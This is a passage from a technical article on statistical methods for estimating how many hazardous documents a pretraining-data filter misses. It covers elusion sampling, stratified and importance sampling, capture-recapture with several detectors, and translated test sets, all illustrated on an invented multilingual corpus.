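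Roitblat, who was broadly sympathetic, compared the final sample with one that Losey had drawn at the start. The proportion of relevant documents had fallen by about 28%, from 2 in 1,507 to 1 in 1,065, so he put recall at 28%. He acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, but maintained that 28% was still the best estimate. That estimate is very fragile, because one more relevant document in the final sample would have made it negative.

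Gordon Cormack, another information scientist, argued that Losey could be sure about recall only by assuming the worst end of the interval. Webber commented that random sampling can rarely put a reassuring upper bound on a very rare event. According to Losey, Webber calculated that even a loose bound would have required reading 100,000 documents. Losey replied that he had tested elusion and never claimed a recall figure. He argued that the law requires reasonable effort and that ever larger samples waste money, particularly when reviewers disagree so often about what is relevant.

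This seems a fair defence of a legal search. But by the rule of three, the collection could still have held almost 2,000 highly relevant documents that Losey had missed. A court deciding whether he had tried hard enough might accept that risk. A developer needs to know how much the filter missed, because a model will train on that text however reasonable the effort was.

### Testing again after a failure

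Roitblat suggested that when an elusion test fails, the searcher should adjust the search to catch the documents that turned up, then draw a new sample. Lewis and colleagues object that a searcher who repeats this until a sample comes back clean is likely to stop on a sample that is clean by chance. Suppose the team with the invented corpus reads 10,000 documents at a time, and each adjustment to the filter catches the documents just found and little else. The filter passes the first test 45% of the time and at least one of the first three 83% of the time, although its recall has barely moved from 60%. New blocklist terms in a neglected language might well help more than that, but the clean sample is not evidence that they did.

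The remedy is to set the number of tests and the standard for each in advance. Dimm designed a procedure with up to five stages, meant for a recall of about 75%. The team reads random documents from the whole corpus until it has 25 targets. It accepts the filter if the filter removed at least 24 of them, rejects it if the filter removed 14 or fewer, and otherwise continues to 50 targets, then 100, 200 and 400, with tighter limits each time. The limits keep the total chance of accepting a filter with recall below 70% to at most 2.5%. Dimm estimates that the procedure usually requires reading a quarter to a half as many documents as a fixed sample of 400 targets would. In the invented corpus, though, finding even the first 25 targets would require reading about 125,000 random documents.

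## Sampling that looks where missed documents are likely

Reading a random sample is slow because nearly all of it is recipes, football reports and other plainly unrelated text. If the team has even a rough guess about which kept documents might be targets, it can read more of those. The difficulty is keeping the estimate of missed documents valid even if the guess is wrong.

### Sorting the kept documents into groups

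The simplest way to do this is stratified sampling. The team runs a scorer, any automatic procedure that rates how likely a document is to be a target, over every kept document. It sorts the documents into groups by score, draws a random sample from each group, and asks a native expert to label the samples. If the expert finds *b* targets in *n* reads in a group, the group holds about size × b/n targets, and adding up the groups gives an estimate of everything the filter missed:

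missed targets ≈ (size of group 1 × b₁/n₁) + (size of group 2 × b₂/n₂) + ...

Suppose that a second scorer, separate from the filter, ranks the 9,995,000 kept documents of the invented corpus, and that 720 of the 800 missed targets are among its top 50,000. Targets make up 1.44% of that group, 180 times their rate among all kept documents. If the team reads 2,000 documents from the group, it will find about 29 targets and estimate that the group holds 725. It would have to read about 360,000 randomly chosen kept documents to find as many.

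The exact interval for the top group runs from about 490 to 1,040 targets. So the filter missed at least 490 even if the rest of the kept pile contains no targets, and its recall is at most 71%. The upper limit was 78% after 100,000 random reads that found eight targets. Stratified sampling therefore takes relatively little reading to show that a filter is poor. The developer can also learn from the 29 documents what kind of text is getting through.

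A bad scorer does not bias this estimate, as Wei and colleagues explain in proposing the method for social media platforms. The score decides only which group a document goes into. The team knows the exact size of each group and samples each one at random, and a person makes the final judgement on every document. If the scorer is useless in some language, its top 50,000 documents will be a random selection containing about four of the 800 missed targets. The 2,000 reads there will usually find nothing, and the team has wasted them. But any reads it spends on the remaining documents work as ordinary random reads, and over many repetitions the average estimate of missed targets would still be correct. (Recall is a ratio, so small samples still distort it.)

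### The bottom of the ranking

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a team that samples once. Suppose the team also reads 2,000 of the 9,945,000 documents below the top group, which contain the other 80 missed targets. There is a 98.4% chance that it finds none and estimates about 725 missed targets and a recall of 62%, close to the truth. In the other 1.6% of cases it finds a target, which adds nearly 5,000 to the estimated number of missed targets and lowers the estimated recall to 17%. The estimated number of missed targets is correct on average only because it is usually a little too low and occasionally far too high.

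The team found no targets in the 2,000 documents it read from the lower group. By the rule of three, the prevalence there could still be as high as 0.15%, or about 15,000 more missed targets, so the team can guarantee a recall of only 7%. If it had read 4,000 documents at random from the whole kept pile and found no targets, it could have guaranteed 14%. Stratifying weakened the guarantee because the team read half as many documents from the bulk of the pile.

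Reading more of the top group won't fix this. Even if the team read all 50,000 documents and counted exactly 720 targets, it would still need to read about 62,000 documents from the lower group without finding a target to certify a recall of 50%, and there would be a 39% chance of finding one. Assuming that targets get rarer as the score falls doesn't help much either. If 2,000 reads just below the cut-off find nothing, prevalence could still be 0.15% there and in everything beneath it. After 4,000 reads, the team can report a best estimate of 62% for recall and an upper limit of about 71%, but no useful lower limit.

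### Dividing the labels among the groups

The team must also decide how many documents to read in each group. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, compared three rules. Proportional allocation follows group size. In the invented corpus it would put 20 of 4,000 reads in the top group, which is hardly better than random sampling. Equal allocation gives every group the same number. Optimal allocation minimises the variance of the estimate:

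reads in a group ∝ size × √(prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

With the invented figures, this rule puts 17% of the reads in the top group and 83% in the lower one. The lower group has few targets, but it is so large that a small error in its estimated prevalence has a large effect on the overall estimate. With this split, about 14,600 reads would give the same standard error as 100,000 random reads. This overstates the benefit, though, because most samples of that size would contain no targets from the lower group, and the team would then underestimate its uncertainty.

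Kumar and Raj studied accuracy, not recall, on three datasets. On one, equal allocation reduced the number of labels needed for an average error of one percentage point from 284 to 118. On another, it did worse than random sampling for six of the seven ways they tried of forming groups. The same could happen when testing a hazard filter in a neglected language. If the scorer were useless, reading 2,000 documents from each of the two groups would double the variance compared with reading 4,000 at random.

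Optimal allocation depends on the prevalence in each group, which the team doesn't know. Wei and colleagues estimate it with a small pilot sample from each group. On news comments, their best combination of choices reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. In six Reddit communities, where 1.5% to 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, the method reduced it by 15% to 42%, even though they had trained the scorer on a different community.

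Wei and colleagues' detailed advice does not suit much rarer targets. They recommend groups of equal size, and used eight on Reddit, but an eighth of the invented kept pile is 1.25 million documents. Even if that group contained every missed target, its prevalence would be only 0.064%. Pilots are also a problem, because a pilot of 50 documents from the lower group would find nothing, which suggests that the group needs no more reading. To avoid this, they add one imaginary target and one imaginary non-target to each pilot. In the invented corpus, this would imply a prevalence of about 2% in the lower group, higher than the true prevalence in the top group, so almost all the remaining labels would go to the lower group. A team with targets this rare probably has to choose the split by judgement and fix it in advance.

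### Giving each document its own chance

Importance sampling does away with groups and gives every document its own chance of selection, usually higher for higher scores. To undo the distortion, the team gives each find a weight, which is the document's chance under random sampling divided by the chance it actually had. A target that was 50 times as likely to be drawn counts for a fiftieth as much. If *q* is a document's chance of selection on each draw and the team makes *n* draws, then

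missed targets ≈ sum of 1 / (n × q) over the targets found

Stratified sampling is a special case. If half of 4,000 draws go to the top 50,000 documents, each of those documents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked on each draw. Over all 4,000 draws, each is picked 1/25 times on average, so each target found counts as 25, and 29 finds give an estimate of 725 targets.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that when targets are rare, random sampling needs many labels to estimate recall but not to estimate accuracy, so recall estimates gain more from sampling where targets are likely. Their method also updates each item's chance of being sampled after each batch of labels, so that sampling improves as the team learns where targets are. In one test, about one in a thousand pairs of records matched. Random sampling and proportional stratified sampling estimated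 F1, which combines precision and recall, with a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favoured promising pairs.

The proof that the estimate converges on the right answer requires that every item that could affect the result has some chance of selection, and that the weights don't vary too much. A scorer that rules out part of the corpus breaks the first condition, and one that gives some targets a tiny chance of selection makes the second harder to meet.

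Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models under the name "active testing". *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a surrogate model's predicted labels to choose which test items to label when labels are expensive. Its estimator stays unbiased even though the choice is selective, so any gain over random sampling has to come from choosing well. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) also estimates the average loss over a fixed pool from a small number of labels. An elusion rate fits that framework if a missed target has a loss of 1 and every other kept document has a loss of 0.

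*PRECISE* (2026), a method for evaluating search rankings, combines a few expert labels with many from a language model. With this method, 30 expert-labelled queries plus 3,000 labelled by the model worked almost as well as the same 30 plus 60,000. But 30 random documents from the invented kept pile would include a missed target only about once in 400 attempts, so selective sampling has to come first here. Otherwise, the experts would have almost no chance to correct the model on the cases that matter.

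### Calibrating while sampling

Good sampling chances depend on knowing how likely each document is to be a target, and raw scores are often a poor guide to that. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, deal with both problems at once, for image classifiers that look for rare categories. Their algorithm needs only the classifier's score and decision for each item. It repeats four steps:

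1. **Calibrate.** The algorithm turns scores into probabilities, so that about 30% of the items it rates at 30% really are targets. It does this by isotonic regression, which fits a curve to the labels so far and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Before there are any labels, it fits the curve to the classifier's own decisions.
2. **Set the sampling chances.** A formula that Sawade and colleagues had derived gives the chances that minimise the variance of the estimate, using the calibrated probabilities and the current estimate of performance, which starts at 0.5.
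3. **Label.** People label a batch drawn with those chances. The first batch has 10 items, and each later one is twice as large as the one before.
4. **Estimate.** The algorithm computes a weighted estimate of performance and returns to the first step with all the labels so far. The final figure is a weighted average of the estimates from the last few rounds.

Poms and colleagues estimate F1, but their formula covers recall if one parameter, α, is set to 0. If P is the probability that a document is a target and R is the filter's recall, the rule becomes

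removed document: chance ∝ (1 − R) × √P

kept document: chance ∝ R × √P

Because of the square root, a document that is four times as likely to be a target is only twice as likely to be sampled. With a recall of 60%, a kept document is one and a half times as likely to be sampled as a removed document with the same probability of being a target. In the invented corpus, if every document had the average prevalence of its group, the best sampling for recall would give 5% of the labels to removed documents, 17% to the scorer's top 50,000 and 79% to the rest, where targets are rarest (the shares are rounded).

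Poms and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, treating each category as a separate rare target. With fewer than 100 labels, the mean squared error of the F1 estimate was below 0.01, which means a typical error of less than 0.1. The algorithm needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods, and it outperformed the same kind of importance sampling without calibration. Labels chosen for one classifier were also useful for testing similar ones, with at most double the mean squared error. A developer who revises a filter could therefore reuse some of the labels, provided the revision was not based on them.

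These results are encouraging for a hazard filter but don't apply to it directly. The categories made up roughly one image in a thousand, while missed targets are about 12 times rarer than that among the kept documents in the invented corpus. An error of 0.1 is also large for distinguishing 80% recall from 90%.

### The cost of ignoring low scores

The algorithm succeeds partly because, for rare categories, Poms and colleagues sample only from the highest-scored items. The number of eligible items is 3 × (round + 1) × the number that the classifier marked as positive. The example filter removed 5,000 documents, so 30,000 documents would be eligible in the first round and 90,000 in the fifth, after 310 labels. The other 99% of the corpus could not be sampled.

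Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample the items the classifier missed, but argue that the drop in variance far outweighs the slight bias. That is reasonable for their photographs, because most images of a category tend to score high even when they fall just short of the classifier's threshold. They also tested labelling only the highest-scored images, which failed on the large dataset because it didn't reach the images the classifier had missed.

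How well this method measures a hazard filter's misses depends on how many of them the ranking places within the eligible range. If it places 720 of the 800 missed targets there, estimated recall will settle near 62.5% instead of 60%, a tolerable error. If it places only 200 there, estimated recall will settle near 86%. More labels would make that wrong estimate look more certain, because the range widens very slowly and would still cover under 2% of the corpus after ten rounds and 10,230 labels.

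Their algorithm also ranks items by the score of the classifier under test. In a two-stage filter, that classifier has never scored most of the kept documents, so a team would do better to rank by a separate scorer.

The remedy is a floor, a minimum chance of selection for every document. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing targeted sampling with plain random sampling. They proposed this so that labels could be reused to estimate other measures. If a fifth of the draws are random, no document's weight can exceed five. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a floor when estimating the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. To set an item's chance of selection, Pinterest adds a small constant to its risk score and multiplies the sum by its views.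 Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. In production, this raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated how strongly sampling should favor high scores. Using the raw score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring it. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but cut the effective sample size, by a standard measure of uneven weights, to only 8% of the nominal size. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the raw score. Because a low-scoring violation gets a very large weight if sampled, they flag any estimate dominated by a few heavily weighted violations.

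A floor keeps the estimate unbiased, but it doesn't make rare targets easier to find. If a fifth of 4,000 draws are random, the team reads 800 random documents from the kept pile. Even if none of them is a target, the pile could still contain about 37,000 missed targets that the scorer can't detect. If one target did turn up at the lowest possible chance of selection, it alone would add about 12,500 to the estimate.

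### Scores in another language

A scorer trained mostly on English can give lower scores in another language but still rank documents correctly, which calibration can fix, or it can rank them wrongly, which calibration can't fix. In the first case, a German leaflet on heart disease might score 0.2 where its English version would score 0.8, while a German obituary scores 0.05 instead of 0.2. Isotonic regression on German labels can correct these scores because it uses only their order. Fitting it to English labels, or fitting one curve to all languages together, can't. Because scores may not be comparable across languages, a team should also select the top-scoring documents separately in each language. A single cut-off for all languages would leave the German leaflet out of the group the team reads most heavily.

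The scorer can also rank documents in the wrong order. If it responds mainly to international drug names, a German price list from a pharmacy will outrank a forum post that explains in everyday words how to take heart tablets. Isotonic regression cannot correct this order, because it never gives a higher score a lower probability. Labeling documents from the top of the ranking can show that the price lists are harmless, but not where the useful posts are.

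The Reddit results suggest that sampling can still work after a change of setting. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated scores worse at separating violations from other content, the bias stayed below 0.3%, but the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. Neither study changed the language, though. Violations in the simulation were also about 60 times as common as missed targets are in the invented kept pile, and even the worst scorer ranked many violations high. In a low-resource language, a team should probably expect a larger loss. It should also track how many targets it finds, because Dobi and colleagues found that this number fell as the scores got worse, while their measure of effective sample size hardly changed.

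### Scorers that differ from the filter

A second scorer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the filter. One option is a multilingual embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, even across languages. The team can score each document the filter kept by how close it is to known English targets. The German leaflet would then rank high if the model had learned enough German, even if the leaflet contains no blocklist terms. But embedding models also learn from text that leans towards English, so they may fail in the same low-resource languages as the filter. If the filter's classifier is built on a similar model, the two are even more likely to miss the same documents.

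Another option is to search the corpus for words in the language itself. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a searchable index of about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from the web corpus used to train a Swiss language model. An index lists every word and the documents that contain it, so a search doesn't have to scan the whole corpus. The German part took nearly eight hours to process. As a trial, they searched for lists of slurs and curse words in each language. On the German index, most kinds of query averaged under a fifth of a second, but searches that allow for spelling errors took about 3.5 seconds.

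At that speed, a team could try hundreds of everyday words that an English blocklist lacks. To find the heart documents, they could search for "Bluthochdruck" and patients' colloquial words for their tablets. But the queries that Altemir Marinas and colleagues describe all match words rather than meanings, and their main text processing reduces words to their roots by English rules. A search for "Bluthochdruck" would probably miss longer compounds that contain it, such as "Bluthochdruckpatienten" (patients with high blood pressure), unless the team listed them too. Searches in languages with many word endings are likely to miss even more.

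A search engine also ranks its results, so a team that reads only the first page of hits cannot tell how likely any document was to be selected. The documents it finds can show that the filter misses some weapons-relevant text, but they can't be used to estimate how much. To make that estimate, the team should count all the kept documents that match its word list and read a random sample of them. It can do the same with the top of the embedding ranking, as long as it assigns any document that falls into both groups to only one. The documents that both methods pick out are worth recording, because the overlap can be used to estimate how many weapons-relevant documents both missed.

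## Using the overlap between two detectors

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture, which dates from the 1890s, to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot count directly. For example, a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Some weeks later she catches 80 fish and finds marks on 20 of them. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the lake holds about 400. Epidemiologists now use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from every register.

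A team testing a hazard filter can treat the targets that the filter removed as the first catch. A second detector, such as a word search in the language or an embedding ranking, supplies the other. It must search the whole corpus, because a detector that searched only the kept documents would have no overlap with the filter. Once labellers have confirmed which of the flagged documents are targets, the Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates the total:

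total targets ≈ (found by the filter × found by the second detector) / found by both

In the invented corpus, the filter finds 1,200 targets and the second detector finds 900. If 540 documents are in both groups, the total is 1,200 × 900 / 540 = 2,000, and the filter's recall is 1,200 / 2,000 = 60%. Dividing the overlap by the number the second detector found, 540 / 900, gives the same recall. The team is using those 900 targets as a sample and counting how many the filter removed.

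Using the overlap between two detectors takes far less reading than random sampling. If a fifth of the documents the second detector flags are targets, labellers read 4,500 documents to find the 900 targets, and the exact interval for recall runs from 57% to 63%. Reading 100,000 random kept documents gave an interval of 43% to 78%.

The Lincoln-Petersen formula is biased when the counts are small, as they will be in many low-resource languages. For such cases, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend Chapman's version:

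total targets ≈ (found by the filter + 1) × (found by the second detector + 1) / (found by both + 1) − 1

When the filter finds 12 targets, the second detector finds 9 and 5 are in both, Chapman's version lowers the estimate from 21.6 to 20.7. It also gives an estimate when the overlap is zero, where the original formula divides by zero. In the larger example it gives 1,999 instead of 2,000, which makes no practical difference.

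### When both detectors catch the easy documents

The formula works only if the two detectors are independent, meaning that the filter is as likely to catch a target that the second detector found as one that it missed. Suppose instead that both detectors are good at the same easy documents, and the overlap is 750. The estimated total is then 1,440 and recall appears to be 83%, although the filter has not changed. The full counts, which the team would never have, are these:

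| | Second detector finds | Second detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes | 750 | 450 | 1,200 |
| Filter keeps | 150 | 650 | 800 |
| Total | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The filter catches 83% of the targets that the second detector finds, but only 41% of the others. The team cannot discover this because it doesn't know that both detectors missed 650 documents, a number the formula estimates as 90. The exact interval for recall, 81% to 86%, is slightly narrower than the interval around the correct estimate, so the team would see no sign of the error in the statistics.

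Dependence between the detectors can also make recall look too low. If the team builds its second detector from everyday words because the filter misses them, the overlap may be too small. Spoor and colleagues note that dependence can work in either direction. But two detectors that search for the same subject will more often find the same easy texts, which makes recall look too high. Cancer registries have a similar problem when they match death certificates with hospital records, because severe cases are more likely to appear in both.

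For hazard filters, the easy documents are probably those that look most like English research papers. Two detectors trained on the same English labels will both be better at detecting such text, and two that depend on international drug and gene names will both miss the forum post about heart tablets. Two classifiers built on the same language model will also share its weaknesses.

Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, so replacing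 a weak second detector with a stronger one could make the two detectors' errors more dependent.

The overlap depends on whether two models fail on the same questions, but Kim and colleagues measured whether they make the same mistake on a question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring shared failures. It compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since even excellent forecasters will all be wrong when something unlikely happens. Neither result can be used to calculate how dependent two hazard filters are, but both make independence a poor default assumption.

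### Putting a range on the dependence

A team that can't rule out dependence can calculate what different amounts of it would imply. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, describe dependence with an odds ratio. In the table above, the odds that the filter removes a target are 750 to 150 if the second detector finds it and 450 to 650 if it doesn't. Dividing the first odds by the second gives about 7.2. Independent detectors have an odds ratio of 1. For any assumed ratio,

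targets missed by both ≈ odds ratio × (found only by the filter × found only by the second detector) / found by both

With the three counts the team can see, the results are:

| Assumed odds ratio | Targets missed by both | Total targets | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1,440 | 83% |
| 2 | 180 | 1,530 | 78% |
| 5 | 450 | 1,800 | 67% |
| 7.2 | 650 | 2,000 | 60% |
| 10 | 900 | 2,250 | 53% |

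If the team believes only that the ratio lies between 1 and 10, it should report a recall of 53% to 83%, before allowing for sampling error. Sun and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to estimate the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels from three overlapping surveys. The team could first estimate the ratio in English, where it may have labelled targets and can count those that both detectors miss. The ratio may well be higher in a language that both detectors handle badly, so the English value is better as the low end of the range than as a best guess.

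### Detectors that use different signals

The best way to reduce dependence is to choose a second detector that uses different evidence from the filter. If the filter classifies documents by their text, the second detector could use where they come from, for instance by flagging pages that patient-support sites link to. It could then find the forum post about heart tablets whatever words the post uses. Some dependence would remain if those sites mostly link to official leaflets, which the filter also catches.

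A second catch is certain to be independent of the first only if it is a simple random sample. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call such a sample an "anchor stream" and show that the other source can then be unrepresentative to any degree. They apply this to breast cancer recurrence in Georgia, adding a random sample of 200 patients to the existing reports of recurrence.

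Targets in a web corpus are much rarer than recurrence among cancer patients, so for a filter an anchor stream takes as much reading as any other random sample. Instead of Chapman's estimator, Doerfler and colleagues prefer one that counts all the known cases and scales up only the cases that the random sample adds. For a filter, this is the same as adding the 1,200 removed targets to the number of missed targets estimated from the elusion rate.

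### Adding a third detector

With three detectors, the team can observe some of the dependence instead of assuming it. Suppose that a third detector finds 600 of the 2,000 targets. Among those 600, the team can count every combination, including the targets that both other detectors missed:

| | Third detector finds | Third detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and second detector both find | 363 | 387 |
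| Only the filter finds | 117 | 333 |
| Only the second detector finds | 47 | 103 |
| Neither finds | 73 | unknown |

In the left column, the odds ratio between the filter and the second detector is (363 × 73) / (117 × 47), or about 4.8. If the same ratio holds in the right column, the unknown number is 4.8 × 333 × 103 / 387, or about 427. The estimated total is then 1,850 and the estimated recall is 65%, much closer to the true 60% than the 83% estimated from two detectors.

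This is a simple case of a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of each count as a sum of effects for the detectors and for their combinations. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for estimating population sizes, traces the use of these models in capture-recapture to work by Fienberg in 1972. The number of targets that all the detectors missed is unknown however many detectors there are, so the model has to make some assumption about it. With three detectors, the usual assumption is that the dependence between two of them is the same whether or not the third finds the document. That is slightly wrong here, because the documents that the third detector misses include more of the hard ones. The true number of targets that all three missed is 577.

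The estimate can also change a lot when counts are small. Sun and colleagues illustrate their notation with an invented population of 100 people, 51 of whom appear in at least one of three samples. The same calculation estimates that 74 people are missing from all three, when the true number is 49. Only one person is in all three samples, and adding a second such person would double the estimate to 148.

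The estimate also depends on the choice of model. The review article *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues estimated the number of articles missing from two medical literature reviews. A model they selected by hand gave 82 and 140, while an automatic procedure for choosing the model's terms gave 127 and 188. The true numbers were unknown, so the comparison doesn't show which method was better. A team that reports the interval from only one model will probably understate its uncertainty.

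### Checks within document types

Two detectors can be independent within every type of document and still be dependent overall. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) illustrates this with two equally populous regions and two lists, one mostly covering the first region and the other mostly covering the second. Within each region, being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other, but across the population the lists overlap little.

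For detectors that prefer the same documents, the effect is the reverse. Suppose that half of the 2,000 targets are technical documents and half use everyday language:

| | Technical | Everyday | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the filter | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Found by the second detector | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Found by both | 720 | 30 | 750 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,440 |

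The detectors are independent within each type, so estimating the types separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 2,000, while pooling them gives 1,440. A large gap between the two totals is a sign that the detectors are dependent in the pooled data. The separate estimates also show that the filter catches 90% of technical targets but only 30% of everyday ones.

This approach makes the estimates less precise. The everyday estimate depends on an overlap of 30 documents, and its 95% interval runs from about 710 to 1,250 targets. That uncertainty alone means overall recall could be anywhere from 53% to 70%. The check is also limited to types that somebody has thought of and that both detectors sometimes find. If the corpus contains 200 targets in a regional dialect that neither detector can process, the counts will include none of them.

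### The record in literature searches

Most tests of capture-recapture on documents come from systematic reviews, in which medical researchers try to find every study on a question. Spoor and colleagues searched one diabetes journal for clinical trials, once through Medline and once by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials and that the two searches together had missed two of them, with an interval of zero to six. The hand search missed trials because people overlooked articles, and the Medline search missed them because Medline lacked the right index terms, so it is fairly plausible that the misses were independent. A review of trauma care described in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* found 40 articles and missed an estimated three.

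Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, applied the method to four databases in a review of software that helps doctors manage osteoporosis. At title and abstract screening, the databases had supplied 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 potentially relevant articles, or 68%. At full-text screening, they had supplied 42 of an estimated 49. In critical care medicine, Lane, Dykeman and colleagues (2013) got a much wider spread, estimating that their search had found 79% of the articles that belonged in the review but only 15% of those that a database search could have returned (4,462 of 28,839). The interval for the 28,839 estimate was 12,393 to 70,990.

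These figures are estimates with nothing to check them against, though they are often cited as evidence that the method works. Kastner and colleagues themselves called for more studies before anyone relied on the method to decide when to stop searching.

Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, did have the answers. They simulated reviews on 94 collections in which people had already labelled every document. Four different classifiers and a random sampler took turns proposing documents to read, and the program recorded how many of the five had proposed each relevant one. Chao's estimator then gives

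missed by all ≈ (found by exactly one)² / (2 × found by exactly two)

If most of the documents found so far have turned up only once, many more have probably not turned up at all. In one collection with 120 relevant documents, the five had found 92 after 500 reads, 40 of them once and 33 twice. The formula estimates that 24 documents were missed, for a total of 116. When some documents are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the total, so it tends to overstate recall.

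Over 2,820 simulated reviews, the estimate overstated recall. When estimated recall reached 95%, true recall averaged 84%, and only 10% of the reviews had reached 95%. A regression-based variant averaged 88%. Stopping only when the upper end of the interval for the total number of relevant documents implied 95% recall worked better, with an average of 95.9%, but 30% of the reviews still fell short of 95%.

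Not all of this error comes from dependence. Bron and colleagues recalculated the estimate every ten reads and stopped the first time it passed, which has the same flaw as repeating an elusion test until a sample comes back clean. A team that calculates recall once, on a fixed set of finds, avoids that problem. In other ways the simulations were easier than a hazard filter's task. Relevant documents typically made up 1.5% to 2.8% of a collection, about a hundred times their share of the invented corpus. About a fifth of the reads were random, so the review could find documents that no classifier ranked highly. In the invented corpus, random reads would find almost no relevant documents, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the classifiers.

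## Translated test sets

All the methods so far require someone who can label documents in the language being tested. With a translated test set, experts label documents in English, where experts are easier to find, and the team then translates them. If a biologist marks an English document as a target, a faithful German translation is also a target, so no German reader has to judge the biology.

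### The same documents in two languages

The team takes English documents that experts have labelled as targets, translates each one, and runs the filter on both versions. Because each document is compared with its own translation, any difference in recall must come from the language or the translator's changes. If the team compared 400 English documents with 400 unrelated German ones, a difference might also come from topic, length or source.

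Suppose the filter catches 392 of 400 documents in English and 300 in translation:

| | Caught in translation | Missed in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in English | 297 | 95 | 392 |
| Missed in English | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Recall is 98% in English and 75% in translation, with an exact interval of 70% to 79% for the translations. The filter made the same decision on both versions of 302 documents, so the estimated effect of language depends on the other 98. If *b* is the number caught only in English, *c* the number caught only in translation and *n* the number of pairs, then

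difference in recall = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here the difference is 23 percentage points and the standard error is 2.2, so the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 27 points. (This shortcut is safe with 98 changed decisions, but with only a handful the team should use an exact method.)

Two separate samples of 400 would have given almost the same interval, because the filter catches nearly everything in English. Pairing narrows the interval much more when a team compares two versions of a filter. Suppose adding German words to the blocklist raises the number of translations caught from 300 to 320, with 25 new catches and 5 new misses. The improvement is 5 percentage points, with an interval of 2.4 to 7.6. If the team had tested each version on a different set of 400 documents, the interval would have been −0.8 to 10.8, too wide to be confident that the new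 words helped.

Each of the 400 documents should come from a different source, because several versions of one paper, like those in O'Brien and colleagues' test set, give less information than the same number of separate documents.

The test can also show which stage of a filter fails. If the blocklist escalates 320 of the 400 translations and the classifier removes 300 of those, 80 of the 100 misses happened because the classifier never ran. The team can run the classifier on those 80. If it flags 60 of them, a better German blocklist could raise recall on this test set to as much as 90%. If it flags only 5, the classifier needs improvement too.

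A team that improves the filter this way should keep some documents aside for the final test. The filter also shouldn't have trained on the English originals, because it may recognise them in English, which would exaggerate the effect of language. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related problem with benchmarks. Most multilingual ones are translations of older English ones, so if the English questions have leaked into training data, the translations are probably contaminated too. The Forum recommends protected test sets that developers replace regularly.

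### What the 75% measures

The test measures recall on translated English documents. Recall on native documents, which people originally wrote in the language, may be higher or lower.

A filter's recall can be lower on text originally written in a language than on text translated into it, because translators often keep English technical terms. If a machine translator leaves "beta blocker" and "diastolic" in an otherwise German leaflet, the English blocklist will flag it, but it would miss the same leaflet written by a German author. Suppose the filter catches 300 of 400 translated documents, and 60 of those catches depend on leftover English terms. Replacing those terms with the usual German ones would then lower recall from 75% to 60%.

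Translators also make informal writing more standard. A forum post about "the little white pills for my ticker" may become a tidy sentence about heart medication, which looks more like the classifier's training text. And a translated set contains only subjects that somebody wrote about in English, so it will not include a home remedy for heart trouble that people discuss only in one region of Germany.

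Content lost in translation makes the filter's measured recall too low. A translator might render "stroke" as the swimming movement, skip a table of doses or stop halfway through a long document. If the translation no longer contains what made the original a target, the filter should keep it, but the test counts that as a miss. If 20 of the 400 translations lost their relevant content and the filter kept all 20, its recall on the other 380 is 79%.

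The published evidence that these problems matter is mostly qualitative. The Forum says that translated benchmarks introduce "translationese" (the unnatural style typical of translations) and drift in meaning, but gives no figures. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI safety institutes and offices from several countries and the EU translated safety tests for language models into nine languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Although they used both human and machine translation and native speakers validated the results, they concluded that literal translation is insufficient. For example, English names left in the prompts created mixed-language text that made the tests less effective. All the prompts were originally in English, so the exercise couldn't compare them with native prompts.

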